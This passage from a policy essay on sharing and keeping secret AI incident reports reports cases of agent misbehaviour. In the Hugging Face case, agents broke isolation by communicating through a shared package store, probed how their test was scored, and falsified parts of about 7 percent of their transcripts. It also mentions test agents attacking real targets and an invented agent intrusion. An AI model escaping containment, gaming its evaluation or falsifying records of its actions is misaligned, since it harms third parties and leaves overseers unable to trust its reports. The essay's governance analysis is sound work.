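Fear of disclosure is one obstacle to sharing, and confidentiality requirements can be another. In its 2000 rule on foreign regulators, the FDA wrote that some foreign officials were reluctant to sign confidentiality statements because they did not know who had the authority to sign, or worried that the statement might count as an international agreement and require legislation. Stricter secrecy terms could make officials more reluctant to sign.

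The second premise is probably true, but the effect may be small for a developer that mainly fears lawsuits at home. People who sue it there can already seek its original logs, even if the Australian government keeps its copy secret.

### Learning from other people's failures

Denmark also provides some evidence for the third premise. When the authority analysed its reports of aircraft entering runways without permission, it found that most involved leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. This pattern would have been hard to see in any one report. The authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and by Christensen's figures, such incidents in private aviation fell from a peak of 52 a year to 9 in 2006. Some pilots may have stopped reporting, although the total number of reports stayed at about 3,700 a year.

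AI developers could learn from each other in the same way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. Another developer doesn't need to know any of OpenAI's secrets to check whether its own agents could do the same.

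A warning helps only if its recipient acts on it. AISI's test agents attacked real targets a week after OpenAI publicly explained the Hugging Face break-in, although the two failures had different causes.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not justify keeping the whole report secret. They are much stronger reasons to withhold who reported an incident, or how to repeat an attack, than to withhold what went wrong. Other developers can learn from a failure only if someone tells them about it, and the Danish authority publishes an anonymised account of its reports every year.

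### What secrecy costs

Victims need to know that an incident harmed them before they can seek evidence about it. In the invented case, the hosting company would have had no reason to ask a court for anything if it had not noticed the agent during its eleven hours on the servers. Authorities should make sure victims are told about an incident, even when they keep the report confidential.

The public also needs information to judge regulators. *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* argues that the FDA holds an enormous amount of data on whether medicines work but releases very little of it, that this secrecy can be deadly, and that the Freedom of Information Act cannot solve the problem. The comparison with AI works well for the timeline of an incident but badly for exploit details, which can help readers carry out attacks in a way that drug trial data normally cannot.

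Outside researchers can find mistakes in an official or company account. Earlier accounts of the Hugging Face case said the agents were mainly trying to steal the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to understand how it was scored. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, to make it look as if they had run different commands. A regulator that relied on a company's summary of those transcripts might never learn this. OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day as the researchers' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

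Secrecy can also hide officials' failures. The Medicare papers embarrassed Australian officials by showing how slowly they had passed on OpenAI's warning. An official who decides whether to release such papers may be deciding whether to expose a colleague, so someone outside the authority should be able to review that decision.

The case for disclosure is strongest for facts about what happened and how officials responded. It is weakest for an unfixed exploit, because publishing it could harm more people, and for training methods unrelated to the incident.

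### Sending a document abroad and getting it back

Strong protection for foreign documents could tempt an authority to disguise its own documents as foreign ones. Suppose the FTC writes a memo admitting that it ignored an early warning about the invented incident. It sends the memo to the AI Office, which sends it back on the condition that it stay confidential. The SAFE WEB Act protects "any material" that the FTC obtains from a foreign agency on that condition, which literally includes the returned memo.

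The trick should fail if a reporter asks for the original, which the FTC did not obtain from anyone abroad. Federal law also restricts the FTC from destroying it. But there are less crude versions that could be harder to defeat:

- The AI Office adds comments to the memo, and the FTC treats the whole annotated document as foreign.
- An American official privately asks a foreign colleague to object to the release of a document, then relies on the objection. A judge would struggle to tell this from an objection the foreign government had made unprompted.
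- Two governments agree to work on an incident together in secret. Executive Order 13526 counts information that the United States itself produces under such an arrangement as "foreign government information", so the document does not even have to leave Washington.

No reported case appears to involve an agency deliberately sending its own document abroad and getting it back in order to keep it secret. Loose drafting could make this easier, though. In a confidentiality commitment to Britain's medicines regulator, the FDA promises to protect non-public information that the regulator provides, unless the information's owner authorises its release or the regulator no longer objects. Because this protection depends on who provided the information, it could cover an FDA document that the regulator sends back.

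Under regulations the FDA issued in 1974, it could not share a record with a foreign government and keep it secret from the public. Any record it disclosed to one member of the public had to be available to everyone, and it expressly declined to make an exception for foreign governments. As a result, the FDA shared no confidential information with other regulators until it changed its rules in 1993, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder.

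A narrower rule could prevent abuse without stopping cooperation. A record that an authority held before sending it abroad should keep its existing legal status, and a returned copy should gain no extra protection. The authority would have to keep a dated original and use it to answer requests. It could protect the AI Office's comments separately. Anyone abroad who objects to disclosure should identify particular passages and explain the harm, so that a judge can assess the objection.

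Under this rule, the invented report would still be protected even though an American company wrote it, because no American agency held it before it arrived from Brussels. But a developer might then report to Europe first to get better secrecy at home. Congress could remove that incentive by giving the same protection to reports that developers send directly to an American agency.

### Deciding what to share

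Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the international network of AI institutes. An institute would first ask whether the information would be useful to share, and then ask two questions about risk:

1. Does it contain potentially sensitive or proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or damage national security?

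If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information by default. If the risks are unclear, it should decide case by case. If the risks are high, it should withhold the information from the network for now, though it might share it with a trusted ally.

Definitions of AI incidents belong in the first group. Britain reveals no secrets by telling Japan what it counts as an incident, and common definitions would make an international reporting system easier to build. Detailed reports on cyber incidents at leading AI companies belong in the last group because they could reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model. Thurnherr thinks that the network "in its current state" is not the best place to share them, but that less detailed versions might be suitable.

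This is a sensible starting point, but it fits the invented file imperfectly. Thurnherr focuses mainly on attacks on AI companies, whereas here the company's agent attacked someone else through a flaw in a widely used program. Withholding the exploit details could therefore harm security too, by leaving other organisations exposed. The framework also concentrates on leaks and does not cover whether the recipient's own law could require disclosure, which matters because one poorly protected copy can expose the whole report. Neither question works well for the AI Office's opinion on whether a fine would survive in court.

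Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and that the answers may change, for example if the institutes gain the power to require information from companies.

The Paris Declaration goes further in one respect, by promising to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings and not just share them among institutes. The text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs also calls for a standard format and a public repository, which could include testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results. Thurnherr's framework would treat some of that material more cautiously. It puts detailed evaluation methods in the case-by-case group, because instructions for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse it.

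The publication promise covers evaluations but not incidents. AISI's July incident was both, because agents attacked real people during a planned evaluation. If something similar happened again, it would be unclear from the declaration how much AISI had agreed to publish.

### Releasing part of the invented file

Governments have several options between publishing the whole file and keeping all of it secret.

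| Option | What it protects | Safety value it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual summary without exploit details | The steps of the attack, the training methods and the AI Office's analysis | Engineers cannot reproduce the failure, and outsiders cannot check the summary |
| Separate handling of each part | Only the parts that need protection | Readers may miss connections between the parts, and sorting them delays the report |
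| Inspection without copies | The exploit details and commercial secrets, which stay out of the recipient's files | Officials have less time to study the evidence and cannot test it on their own systems |
| Delayed publication | The exploit until users install a fix, and an investigation until it ends | Others learn late, and victims may miss a deadline to sue |
| Aggregate statistics | The developer's identity and nearly all details | Most of the technical lessons |

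A factual summary could name the file-transfer program, explain how users can protect themselves, and describe the eleven hours on the hosting company's servers, but readers would have to trust whoever wrote it. The AI Office could partly address this by asking an independent reviewer to add a statement about what was left out, as METR did in its investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published findings, but METR opened them by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

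A general policy is best based on handling the four parts separately, because their risks differ so much. The Office could publish the timeline within weeks, give the exploit details only to people who need them to fix or defend systems, and keep the training methods secret. It could publish its analysis, without the legal advice, after deciding whether to fine the developer. In practice, however, the parts overlap. If a timeline lists every command the agent ran, someone could follow it to repeat the attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standardised reports use broad categories and avoid narrative text. This would help, but engineers often need the narrative to understand why a safeguard failed.

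METR's experience also shows how hard it is to inspect evidence without taking it away. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. It then let them return twice to clarify how it had constructed its datasets and to examine a more complete set of transcripts, for a total of six days there. The researchers didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. Australian officials who visited Brussels only once to read the hypothetical file could easily make a similar mistake.

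The company's control over access can affect the findings too. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also says it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgment calls during editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Officials inspecting files at a foreign authority might feel the same pressure to protect their access.

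A delay in publication can be short. METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the period it had investigated. The authority should tell victims well before it publishes, so that they can preserve evidence and meet any deadline for a lawsuit.

Aggregate statistics worked well in Denmark because the authority had thousands of reports a year. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so a reader may be able to guess which one a number describes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that someone could also file carefully crafted reports and combine them with published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. For example, suppose the AI Office publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports. A company that suspects a rival has reported one sandbox escape could file four false reports. If the Office then publishes a total of five, the company can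 subtract its four and confirm the rival's incident.

The Office could make this harder by checking reports before counting them, using broader categories or adding small random errors to the totals. But with so few reports, an error large enough to hide one incident could also hide a real trend.

Different countries' totals are also hard to combine. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that definitions differ on whether near misses count, and that it is unclear whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. AISI's July test could count as one incident, as 10 runs in which an agent misbehaved, or as 19 separate actions. The invented incident could appear four times in an international total, once for each government holding the file, unless those governments gave it a shared reference number.
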